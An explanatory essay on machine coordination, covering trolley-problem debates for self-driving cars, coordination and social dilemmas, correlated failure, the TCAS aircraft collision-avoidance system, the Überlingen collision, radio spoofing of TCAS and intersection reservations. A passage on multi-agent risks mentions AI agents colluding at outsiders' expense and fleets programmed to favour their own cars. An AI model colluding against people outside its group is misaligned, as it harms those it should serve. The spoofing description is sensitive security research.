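# Machine-to-machine coordination: when it removes dilemmas and when it creates correlated failures

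## Three kinds of dilemma and three ways to fail together

In machine-to-machine coordination, machines settle their actions together, by exchanging messages or following a common rule, instead of each choosing alone. Airliners on a collision course do this, and so do teams of AI programs that divide up a job. Such machines are called agents, which are programs or devices that choose actions in response to their surroundings. A protocol is the set of agreed rules for what agents send each other and how they respond. A good protocol can produce outcomes that agents deciding separately would reach only by luck, but it also gives them something in common that can fail for all of them at once.

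The most ambitious hope for coordination is that connected cars would never face a trolley problem. They would use V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything" radio, which links cars with each other, with roadside equipment and with other road users. In the original problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot posed in 1967, the driver of a trolley with failed brakes can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues replaced the trolley with a self-driving car that can carry on into a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. On this view, connected cars would be warned of the trouble and would all make room.

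The nearest published arguments stop short of "never". Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023), in *Ethical V2X*, argue that self-driving cars must cooperate to resolve dilemmas involving several vehicles, which leaves open whether cooperation is enough. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, made a bolder claim in an interview for Berk's (2024) *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* According to him, company simulations showed that no accidents would happen if all drivers, human or machine, kept to five rules, among them not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. This claim depends heavily on every driver complying. David Weinberger, in Digital Trends' *Should your self-driving car kill you to save a school bus*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. He argued that networked cars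 have access to one another's plans, so they can work out which combination of actions saves the most people, and the answer may be to drive one passenger into an abutment to save a busload of children.

### Does the trolley problem describe driving?

Several writers on self-driving cars think this discussion starts from the wrong example. Iagnemma, an executive in the industry, lists the coincidences a real case would need in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*. The driver must notice the coming crash early enough to consider alternatives, must have only one alternative, which is also fatal, and must still have time to steer into it. A car that reacts quickly enough to choose between two victims can usually avoid both. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that the dilemma is unlikely to arise at low speed, and that at high speed the car is unlikely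 to have enough control to choose. The engineer Andrew Chatham said in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) that the job is to stay out of such situations, and that the answer to them is almost always to slam on the brakes.

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects to treating a self-driving car's decisions as single choices with known results. Roff expects these cars to run on something like a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, an agent that cannot observe the full state of the world keeps a running estimate of it, picks the action with the best expected reward (discounting later rewards), and repeats the process a moment later. This process does not resemble a bystander's one-time choice at a trolley switch. Engineers would also have to label the right answers before they could train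 a car on trolley cases, and philosophers disagree about those answers.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the best reply. Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which tells us a good deal about real gases even though no real gas is ideal. Trolley cases isolate the features of an outcome that matter morally, such as whether a car kills someone or merely fails to save them. A car that reasons in probabilities also depends on judgments about which features matter, since it cannot maximise expected value until somebody has decided what is valuable.

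Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied the question in ordinary traffic. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users, where the middle of the lane gave the lowest chance of any collision. On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, accepting more collisions to make them less deadly. Over a million trips some accidents are certain, and a lane position that seems trivial on any single trip helps determine who suffers them.

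The critics are probably right about how often the stark case occurs, and Keeling is right that rarity does not make it irrelevant. The dispute continues. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to the robotaxi company Waymo's talk of a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, and Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023) describes philosophers as divided. But most of the dispute concerns one car making one choice. When several machines are involved, "dilemma" covers situations that communication affects in quite different ways.

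### Coordination problems

In a coordination problem the parties would all accept several joint outcomes and lose only if their choices do not match. Take two cars that meet at a gap wide enough for one, with these costs:

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | 100 | 0 |
| This car waits | 1 | 2 |

Either order of passing is tolerable. A crash is terrible for both, and mutual waiting is a small waste.

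Suppose the cars cannot communicate and nothing marks one of them out to go first. In the symmetric equilibrium, each car goes with the same probability q, and neither can gain by changing its own probability. A car that goes loses 100 if the other also goes and nothing otherwise, an average of 100q. A car that waits loses 1 if the other goes and 2 if it does not, an average of q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. A car will randomise only if both options have the same expected loss, so 100q = 2 − q and q = 2/101, about 2%. Each car's expected loss is 200/101, or about 1.98.

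Nearly all of that is delay. Both cars wait in 96% of meetings, and they crash in about one meeting in 2,550.

If both cars can see the same fair coin toss, and the first car goes on heads and the second on tails, the average loss drops to 0.5 and the crashes stop. Nobody has to enforce the arrangement, because a car told to wait would lose 100 instead of 1 by going, and a car told to go would lose 2 instead of nothing by waiting. Game theorists call such a signal a correlation device. A plain message can serve the same purpose. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its intended action and the others can follow suit, since the announcer has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

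Agents can coordinate without messages if they all follow the same fixed convention. Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when the conventions differ. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but its age hardly explains the result, since each copy had learned a good rule.

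Coordination can resolve some situations that look like trolley problems, such as when a car has an obstacle ahead and another car alongside, and would have to hit one of them if it acted alone. In the simulations of *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (2019), each car continually broadcast both the path it planned to take and the path it would prefer if it could ignore its neighbours' plans. When the first car's preferred path bent around the obstacle, the neighbour and a third car beyond it moved over to make space, without a leader or a vote. If coordination failed, the cars' fallback was to brake hard.

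### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone acts selfishly than if no one does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers are now gains, so higher is better. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent therefore does better by defecting, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both reason this way, each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

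Letting the agents talk first does not help. An agent that means to defect has as much reason to promise cooperation as an honest one, so the promise carries no information. Even a listener who believes the promise does better by defecting, which yields 5 rather than 3. The case of the two cars was different because believing the other's message changed the best response.

An enforceable commitment does change it. Suppose each agent leaves a deposit of 3 with a third party and forfeits it by defecting. Defection now yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperation still yields 3 and 0, so a selfish agent would cooperate. Any forfeit above 2 is enough. Programs that can read each other's code may not need the third party. Hammond and colleagues list the inability to make credible commitments among the main causes of costly conflict, and add that many results on how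 AI agents might overcome it remain theoretical.

The trolley literature also contains a social dilemma that arises before any crash, when people choose which car to buy. Participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues judged it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger when that would save a greater number of pedestrians. Yet Krügel and Uhl note that people like others to buy such cars but would themselves prefer one that protects its passengers no matter what. Better radios would not solve this problem, because it comes from buyers' incentives, but a rule binding on every manufacturer could. The dilemma may also be milder in ordinary traffic. Participants in Krügel and Uhl's survey positioned the car in much the same way when they imagined themselves inside it, though how people move a slider may not predict which car they would buy.

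### Forced harm

Forced harm is a situation in which every available joint action injures someone, so agreement can change only who is hurt and how badly. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead and there is no free space to either side, the car hits them at about 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). A message sent at that moment cannot prevent the collision, because the car needs another 10 metres to stop.

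A warning half a second earlier would have given the vehicle another 10 metres at 20 m/s, just enough to stop, although every tenth of a second of delay in receiving and acting on the warning uses up 2 metres. So in such cases V2X is useful almost entirely before the dilemma arises. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) describes the typical use, a warning that a vehicle several places ahead has braked hard, even where trucks block the view.

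Sidorenko and colleagues worked through a case that shows what coordination can and can't do. Three cars drive in a line at 20, 18 and 20 m/s, with gaps of 12 and 10 metres between them. The first brakes at 6 m/s². The middle car responds after 0.5 seconds and can brake at up to 7 m/s². The last responds after 0.8 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The middle car avoids both neighbours if it brakes at between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s². If it braked as hard as it could, which is Chatham's usual answer, the rear car would hit it. To find the safe range, the middle car needs to know its neighbours' speeds, distances, braking power and timing, and messages are a natural way to get this information.

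With gaps of 5 and 7 metres and everything else the same, the middle car has no safe range of braking. It must brake harder than 6.62 m/s² to avoid hitting the front car, but more gently than 4.14 m/s² to avoid being hit by the rear one. (Sidorenko and colleagues write "less than 6.62" for the first limit, evidently a slip, since in their own list of collisions the middle car hits the front one at every value up to 6.62.) The cars can still exchange messages, but the gaps they kept beforehand make a crash unavoidable.

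A follow-up paper, *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024), allowed for lost messages. In one simulated example, coordinated braking raised the chance of no accident from about 15% to 94%. In another, it could not prevent a collision but made it far more likely that the collision would be mild. Cars could avoid more of these cases by keeping longer gaps, but excessive gaps defeat the purpose of driving cooperatively. The model has only three cars in a straight line and idealised collisions, so the percentages should not be applied to real roads. But I think its main lesson, that some unavoidable crashes will remain, applies to any system that trades distance for traffic flow.

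Many parties to a crash send no messages. Keeling cites the example of a bus that swerves across a two-lane bridge into the path of a self-driving car, which can then hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. Connecting the vehicles would help only if the bus could still follow an instruction. Berk mentions proposals for phones to alert cars to the pedestrians carrying them, which would leave people without phones at a disadvantage. Goodall (2020) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that automated vehicles will crash occasionally even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly.

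When harm is unavoidable, cooperation changes the form of the choice. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) gives an example in which two cars that decide jointly replace their two separate dilemmas with a shared one, between killing pedestrians and colliding head-on. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes cars on a collision course that must decide which of them will leave its planned path for an unsafe one, and someone has to write the rule for that decision.

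### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to act compatibly. Conflict, in their broad usage, is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could have been better for at least one agent and worse for none. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically at the expense of people outside the group.

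The two cars at the gap fit the first category, miscoordination, a little loosely. Strictly, miscoordination requires identical preferences, and each car would rather go first. Hammond and colleagues allow for this, and give the example of two self-driving cars on one road, where the harm of a collision far outweighs anything either could gain by getting ahead. Forced harm falls outside the scheme because agents can cooperate flawlessly and still face it.

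Collusion often begins as the solution to a social dilemma. Two sellers who undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a commitment that raises each seller's payoff from 1 to 3 does so at their customers' expense. Something similar could happen on the road. Berk quotes the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who warned in 2024 that companies could program their cars to favour others in the same fleet when a conflict arises, and that no regulation addressed this. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents become better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse.

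### Correlated failure

Machines can also fail together without any clash of aims. Correlated failure means failures that occur together more often than they would if each machine failed independently. Let each of n machines fail with probability p over some period, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two: 0 if they are independent, 1 if both always fail or survive together. Score each machine 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then dividing by n², gives

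variance of the failed fraction = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 machines each have a failure probability of 0.001, the expected number of failures is one, whatever the correlation ρ between failures. The standard deviation is about 1 when ρ = 0 and about 10 when ρ = 0.1.

A simple mechanism with the same ρ gives an idea of how many machines could fail at once, which the variance alone does not show. Suppose each machine has a 31.6% chance (the square root of 0.1) of depending on a shared service that fails with probability 0.001, and otherwise fails for its own reasons with the same probability. In 999 periods out of 1,000, the service works and fewer than one machine fails on average. In the remaining period, the service fails and about 317 machines fail at once. If the machines were independent, the chance of even ten failing at once would be about one in nine million.

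Engineers who test machines one at a time can measure p but not ρ, which lends some support to Hammond and colleagues' complaint that developers test AI systems in isolation. Enlarging the fleet does not solve the problem, because the variance of the fraction that fails never falls below ρp(1 − p). Correlation harms backups most. Two machines with p = 0.001 both fail once in a million periods if they are independent, but about once in 10,000 if ρ = 0.1. But correlation can help when a job needs all 1,000 machines at once. Independent machines manage it 37% of the time, and those with the shared service about 50%, because their failures are concentrated in fewer periods.

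Machines can fail together in three ways. The first is through a common design. Copies of the same software carry the same flaw, so an input that defeats one copy defeats the rest. AI is especially prone to this because, as Hammond and colleagues note, developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of instances. The second is through a shared input or service, such as a map, a satellite signal or a mobile network, on which machines of different makes may depend. Both are common causes, but variety in design protects against the first and does little about the second. The third is a cascade, in which one machine's reaction causes a problem for the next. The three cars with short gaps are a small example, since the first collision leads to another over a wide range of braking. A cascade takes time, so there is at least a chance to interrupt it.

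Coordination can open any of these routes to joint failure. The coin that helped the two cars at the gap, for example, is a common cause. Suppose it malfunctions in one meeting in 200 and signals both cars to go. The average loss is then about 1, half of what it was without a signal, and each car still does best to follow the signal. But the cars now crash in 0.5% of meetings instead of 0.04%, nearly thirteen times as often.

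## Aircraft that agree which one climbs

Airliners have used a signal of this kind since the early 1990s to decide which of two aircraft climbs and which descends. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if a collision looks likely, tells the pilots how to avoid it. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart.

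Engineers had the basic idea in the 1950s, but the system came into service only after a series of collisions. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress made the system compulsory. The rule took effect at the end of 1993 for aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, and Europe followed in 2000. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, reports at least 25,000 equipped aircraft worldwide. Four American companies make the equipment, all using the same decision logic.

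### From a radio reply to an order to climb

About once a second, TCAS transmits a query called an interrogation. Nearby aircraft reply through their transponders, the radios that also answer ground radar. The reply normally includes the other aircraft's altitude, and its arrival time gives the distance. If the reply arrives a time t after the interrogation, and a transponder takes a known time d to respond, then

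range = c(t − d)/2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. A travel time of 100 microseconds, for example, means that the other aircraft is 15 km away.

TCAS calculates closing speed from successive range measurements, then divides range by closing speed to estimate the time until closest approach. At a distance of 14.4 km, two airliners closing at 480 m/s have 30 seconds, while a light aircraft closing at 120 m/s leaves two minutes. TCAS therefore bases its alerts mainly on time. The estimate is unreliable when aircraft converge slowly, so the system also treats any aircraft within a set distance as close. This distance increases from 0.2 nautical miles near the ground to 1.1 at high altitude. Under either test, TCAS issues an alert only if the other aircraft is also near in altitude or soon will be.

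The first alert is a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with an instruction such as "Climb, climb". The instructions are always vertical because the antennas measure direction too roughly to guide a turn.

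Pilots should begin to respond to an advisory within five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g, usually to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose two aircraft are on course to meet at the same height and both crews receive an advisory 25 seconds beforehand. If each crew uses the full five seconds, then responds as instructed, each aircraft climbs or descends about 460 feet (140 metres) in those 25 seconds. They pass about 920 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends, but they still collide if both climb.

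### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

When TCAS selects a direction, it sends a message to the other aircraft's system through the transponders. An aircraft that is going to pass above sends, in effect, "do not pass above me", and the receiving system can then select only a compatible advisory. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. These 24-bit addresses are unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but they can break the tie because each one is unique.

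This is a pure coordination problem. Neither crew has any reason to care whether it goes up or down, whereas each of the two cars at the gap would rather have gone first. Nobody gains by sending a misleading message, or by disobeying an advisory if the other crew is following theirs. Without a signal or anything else to tell the aircraft apart, the best the crews could do is choose at random, and they would choose the same direction half the time.

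Usually the two aircraft differ in a way that settles which one should climb. If one is higher, it can climb while the lower one descends, and TCAS favours advisories that do not make aircraft cross each other's altitude. Often only one aircraft needs to manoeuvre. In EUROCONTROL's figures, only one of the two receives a resolution advisory in 80% of cases, and both do in 16%. The exchange of messages matters most in that 16%, when both crews act at once with only seconds to get the direction right.

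The scheme depends on working transponders. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flying toward each other at the same altitude collided over Brazil. Both had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's system could not detect the jet and the jet's own system was on standby. The Embraer's crew landed safely, but all 154 people on the Boeing died.

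### How much safer it makes flying

Safety studies express the benefit as a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0% would mean the system prevented every collision, and a ratio of 100% would mean it made no difference. The ratio includes collisions the system causes as well as those it fails to prevent.

EUROCONTROL gives a risk ratio of 4.9% for TCAS 7.1, the current version, which means the system reduces the risk about twentyfold. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters based on US traffic and reported a lower ratio, 1.59%, when both crews respond to their advisories. Both figures come from models. EUROCONTROL's figure covers only the decision logic and leaves out matters such as faulty surveillance, and EUROCONTROL names pilots' responses as the most important single influence on performance. An older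 European study found that fitting TCAS cuts an aircraft's own collision risk by a factor of more than three, however few other aircraft have it.

TCAS chooses advisories using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table computed in advance. To produce the table, engineers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to near-collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then used dynamic programming, a method of optimising a sequence of decisions, to find the best action for each situation. In flight, ACAS X estimates the probable positions and speeds of nearby aircraft about once a second and looks up what to do, which may be nothing. Roff expects self-driving cars to use a similar decision process.

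The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, with TCAS in simulations of close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to EUROCONTROL's summary of the European results, the risk ratio was 4.9% with TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% with ACAS Xa, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot ignored an advisory, the safety benefit was about 47%. Resolution advisories in 12 million simulated flight hours fell from 1,624 with TCAS to 638 with ACAS Xa.

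TCAS still did slightly better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also gave resolution advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS. The missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm from their absence.

Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, but EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. ACAS Xa and TCAS II can coordinate with each other, so airlines do not all have to switch at once. A mixed fleet would use two quite different decision methods, and a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other. Both systems would still depend on transponders, though ACAS Xa warns the crew if their own transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

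### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people (German accident investigators BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), 69 on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing (US Federal Aviation Administration, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*). It was the world's first mid-air collision between two aircraft with working collision avoidance systems (AIN, *German collision was the first of the TCAS era*, 2008).

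The two systems had issued coordinated advisories, a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the Boeing. But seconds before the advisories, the air traffic controller had noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. One crew member pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed their own advisory and descended too. The controller did not know that either crew had received an advisory. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's system issued another advisory, to climb faster.

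Either instruction alone would have kept the aircraft apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's order would have taken the Tupolev safely below it, and if both crews had obeyed TCAS, they would have passed at different heights. The instructions conflicted because two coordinators were in charge and neither had any information about what the other had decided. The same kind of failure occurred when one language model pulled right for an ambulance and the other pulled left.

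The crews had no clear rule for choosing between the two. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators found the international regulations on responding to advisories ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, for its controller training and safety management.

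There had been a warning in January 2001, when a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people between them nearly collided near Yaizu in Japan. The 747's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the DC-10's crew followed an advisory to descend. Violent last-moment manoeuvres avoided a collision but injured 100 people on the 747.

### Why the software did not correct the error

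TCAS can reverse an advisory if the other aircraft does something unexpected. A reversal at Überlingen would have told the Boeing to climb once it was clear that the Tupolev was descending. Version 7.0, then in use, allowed reversals between two equipped aircraft, but it failed to order one if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they converged. This happens when one crew disobeys its advisory and both aircraft descend together from similar heights, which is one of the most dangerous kinds of disobedience.

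Every aircraft with version 7.0 had the same design flaw, which made it a common cause of failure. The flaw mattered only when a crew did not follow an advisory or the other aircraft had no TCAS, so it did not make aircraft fail at the same moment. But it could appear anywhere in the world, and EUROCONTROL counts eight more such events in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen.

Version 7.1 detects this pattern. If at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach, it reverses the instruction to the crew that is complying and changes the other crew's advisory to match what their aircraft is already doing. The software overrides the usual priority of the lower address only in this situation. Version 7.1 also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old wording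 by climbing or descending faster.

The reversal fix makes little difference when both crews follow their instructions. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of that case, the risk ratio fell only from 1.61% to 1.59%. The fix is useful because it tolerates a mistake by one party, which any system of coordination between people and machines has to expect.

Installing the fix took far longer than designing it. Engineers proposed a change to the reversal logic in 2004, according to another report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all aircraft covered by its rules from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. American rules still permit older versions in some airspace.

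The operating rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory, and they answer a conflicting instruction with "Unable, TCAS RA". Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path of any aircraft involved. Pilots may not overrule an advisory even if they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one, or the other aircraft may be about to respond to its own advisory.

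### False aircraft and disabled advisories

The rule that pilots obey advisories immediately is right only if the advisories are genuine, and TCAS cannot authenticate the radio signals it uses to generate them. Security researchers had long suspected that an attacker could exploit this, and in 2024 Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues demonstrated the first working radio attacks in *On a Collision Course*. Using off-the-shelf radio equipment costing about €10,000, they made a certified TCAS unit in a laboratory display nonexistent aircraft and issue resolution advisories against them. They could also switch resolution advisories off, and a crew could restore them only by restarting the system.

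Earlier attempts had failed largely because of how TCAS measures distance. A false aircraft has to appear close to trigger an advisory, so an attacker's reply must arrive within a very short time. This gives TCAS a physical check that systems relying on reported positions lack, though its designers did not intend it as a security measure. Connected cars broadcast their positions to one another, so false messages pose a somewhat different problem for them.

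On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about the two flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. CISA scored each flaw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 10 is the most severe.

| Flaw | Possible effect | CVSS v3.1 | CVSS v4 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS accepts false signals from aircraft | Nonexistent aircraft on the display and unwanted resolution advisories | 6.1 | 6.0 | None available |
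| Some older transponders accept false commands from a supposed ground station | Loss of resolution advisories | 8.2 | 7.1 | ACAS X or a transponder that meets a newer standard |

Airlines can fix only the flaw with the higher score. CISA considered both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory because an attack would need very specific conditions. It knew of no public case.

### The false alerts at Washington

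Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Washington's Ronald Reagan National Airport reported alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts continued for about three hours. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) identified ten affected aircraft from public radio recordings and flight data. Eight received resolution advisories, and three broke off their landings. OPSGROUP, an association for people who run international flights, reported that six of the incidents happened within eleven minutes, that all the crews responded correctly and that no aircraft came too close to another.

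Longo and colleagues used messages that aircraft automatically broadcast during a resolution advisory. The 110 messages reported an intruder at an almost constant altitude, above the arriving aircraft and at a median distance of 370 metres. Yet visibility was at least three miles, no pilot saw an intruder and none appeared on controllers' radar. Faulty equipment was unlikely to be the cause, because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, showed the same behaviour on one stretch of the approach.

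The reported distances did not fit any single fixed point. If they were accurate, the intruder must have flown alongside one arriving aircraft after another without anyone seeing it. The researchers concluded that it was more plausible that a transmitter on the ground had sent signals that made it seem closer than it was. They then built a device that produced this effect in a shielded enclosure, which shows that the explanation is possible but does not confirm it.

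The method for estimating the transmitter's position started with many possible locations and gave more weight to those that fitted each successive report. The best estimate was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the prohibited airspace around the US vice president's residence. In simulated attacks of the most plausible type, the method's median error was 855 metres, so the transmitter could have been inside the zone, but the estimate is not precise enough to identify a particular site.

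The researchers' conference slides go further and give a 94% probability that the transmitter was inside P-56B. The paper's calculation supports only the much weaker claim that P-56B is almost as good a candidate as the best estimate. The average likelihood within a circle representing P-56B is 94.1% of the average within a circle of the same size around the best estimate.

Two members of Congress, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, had already written in a letter of 14 April 2025, after an FAA briefing, that the FAA's analysis of radio signals had attributed the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had deployed near the approach path. They reported ten resolution advisories, some to Coast Guard aircraft, whereas the eight aircraft that received them in the reconstruction were all airline flights. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the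 National Transportation Safety Board had published an explanation.

The letter and the location estimate support each other, and counter-drone equipment is the best explanation so far. If that explanation is right, Longo and colleagues' word for the event, "cyberattack", is misleading insofar as it implies hostile intent. They warn that finding a transmitter does not establish who operated it or why, and that an attacker might choose a site near sensitive airspace to cast suspicion on the government. Who sent the signals, and why, made no difference to the crews. One source of false signals affected ten aircraft in turn, and maintaining each aircraft's equipment perfectly would not have prevented it.

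### Is TCAS worth having without authentication?

If TCAS reduces the collision rate to 4.9% of what it would be without the system, as in EUROCONTROL's model, false signals would have to cause collisions at 95.1% of that original rate before flying without TCAS would be safer. Even if TCAS reduced the risk only by a factor of three, false signals would have to cause collisions at two thirds of the original rate. An attacker can choose the time and place, so past rates do not show what a determined campaign could do. But the margin is large, and the false alerts at Washington led to no collision.

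Several features limit the harm a false signal can do. Switching off resolution advisories leaves an aircraft with roughly the protection it would have had without TCAS, since controllers still keep it apart from others. A false advisory is worse because it makes the aircraft change altitude, but usually only by a few hundred feet. If this takes it towards a real aircraft, TCAS can issue a new advisory that accounts for both threats. EUROCONTROL says that one avoidance manoeuvre can set off another, as could happen among aircraft in a holding pattern, but that this is rare.

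TCAS stops giving resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a false order to descend would be most dangerous. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching terrain also take priority over TCAS. But false satellite-navigation signals can set off a terrain warning in an aircraft cruising far above any mountain, and TCAS then withholds resolution advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends.

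Adding authentication to TCAS would be difficult. TCAS protects an airliner against any aircraft with a transponder that reports altitude, including light aircraft that have no TCAS. If it ignored replies without valid credentials, it would no longer protect against aircraft that lacked them, and an expired credential could hide an aircraft as completely as the failed transponder did over Brazil. If it still accepted unauthenticated replies, an attacker could imitate an old transponder. Longo and colleagues note this difficulty with mixed equipment. Authentication also would not have helped at Überlingen, because every message between the aircraft was genuine.

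The most serious long-term harm from false alerts may be that pilots lose trust in advisories. A crew that doubts an advisory may hesitate or follow the controller instead, while the other crew obeys. The aircraft at Überlingen collided after one crew followed the controller and the other obeyed its advisory. Controllers therefore need to recognise a false source quickly. Longo and colleagues calculate that their method could have narrowed the search at Washington to about 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters, within 40 minutes of the first alert. By their estimate, the transmitter had only a one-in-three chance of being in that area, so a search team might well have found nothing there. Even so, the result would have given controllers evidence of a single transmitter on the ground more than two hours before the alerts stopped.

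## Cars that reserve their place in an intersection

TCAS is a last resort, but a system that coordinates vehicles at a busy crossroads has to work continuously because their paths conflict all day. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed replacing traffic lights with reservations. As a self-driving car approached, it would contact the intersection's control system and book the patches of road it would cross, for the fractions of a second it needed them. Their evidence comes from simulation.

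### From request to reservation

A car may enter the intersection only with a reservation, which it requests from the intersection manager, a computer at the roadside. The request gives the car's expected arrival time and speed, the direction it will take, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them in small time steps. If another car has reserved any of those tiles for the same time, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles for the times needed and sends a confirmation that specifies how the car must cross.

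In this example, an intersection 8 metres square is divided into four square tiles with 4-metre sides, and traffic drives on the right. Car A is heading north and car B east, so both need the south-east tile. Each car is 5 metres long and crosses at a steady 20 m/s. A car occupies a tile from when its front enters until its rear leaves, which takes 9 metres of travel, or 0.45 seconds. Car A sends the first request, for an arrival at 10.00 seconds on a shared clock. Car B then requests an arrival at 10.10 seconds.

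| Tile | Car A | Car B, first request | Car B, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-west | – | 10.10–10.55 | 10.50–10.95 |
| South-east | 10.00–10.45 | 10.30–10.75 | 10.70–11.15 |
| North-east | 10.20–10.65 | – | – |

Both cars would be in the south-east tile between 10.30 and 10.45, so the manager rejects car B's request. Suppose the manager also requires a gap of 0.25 seconds between cars to allow for small timing errors. The earliest car B can enter that tile is then 10.70, so the earliest it can arrive at the intersection is 10.50. It slows briefly on the approach, sends a new request and crosses without stopping, 0.4 seconds later than it first requested. Car A's rear is 5 metres clear of the tile when car B's front enters.

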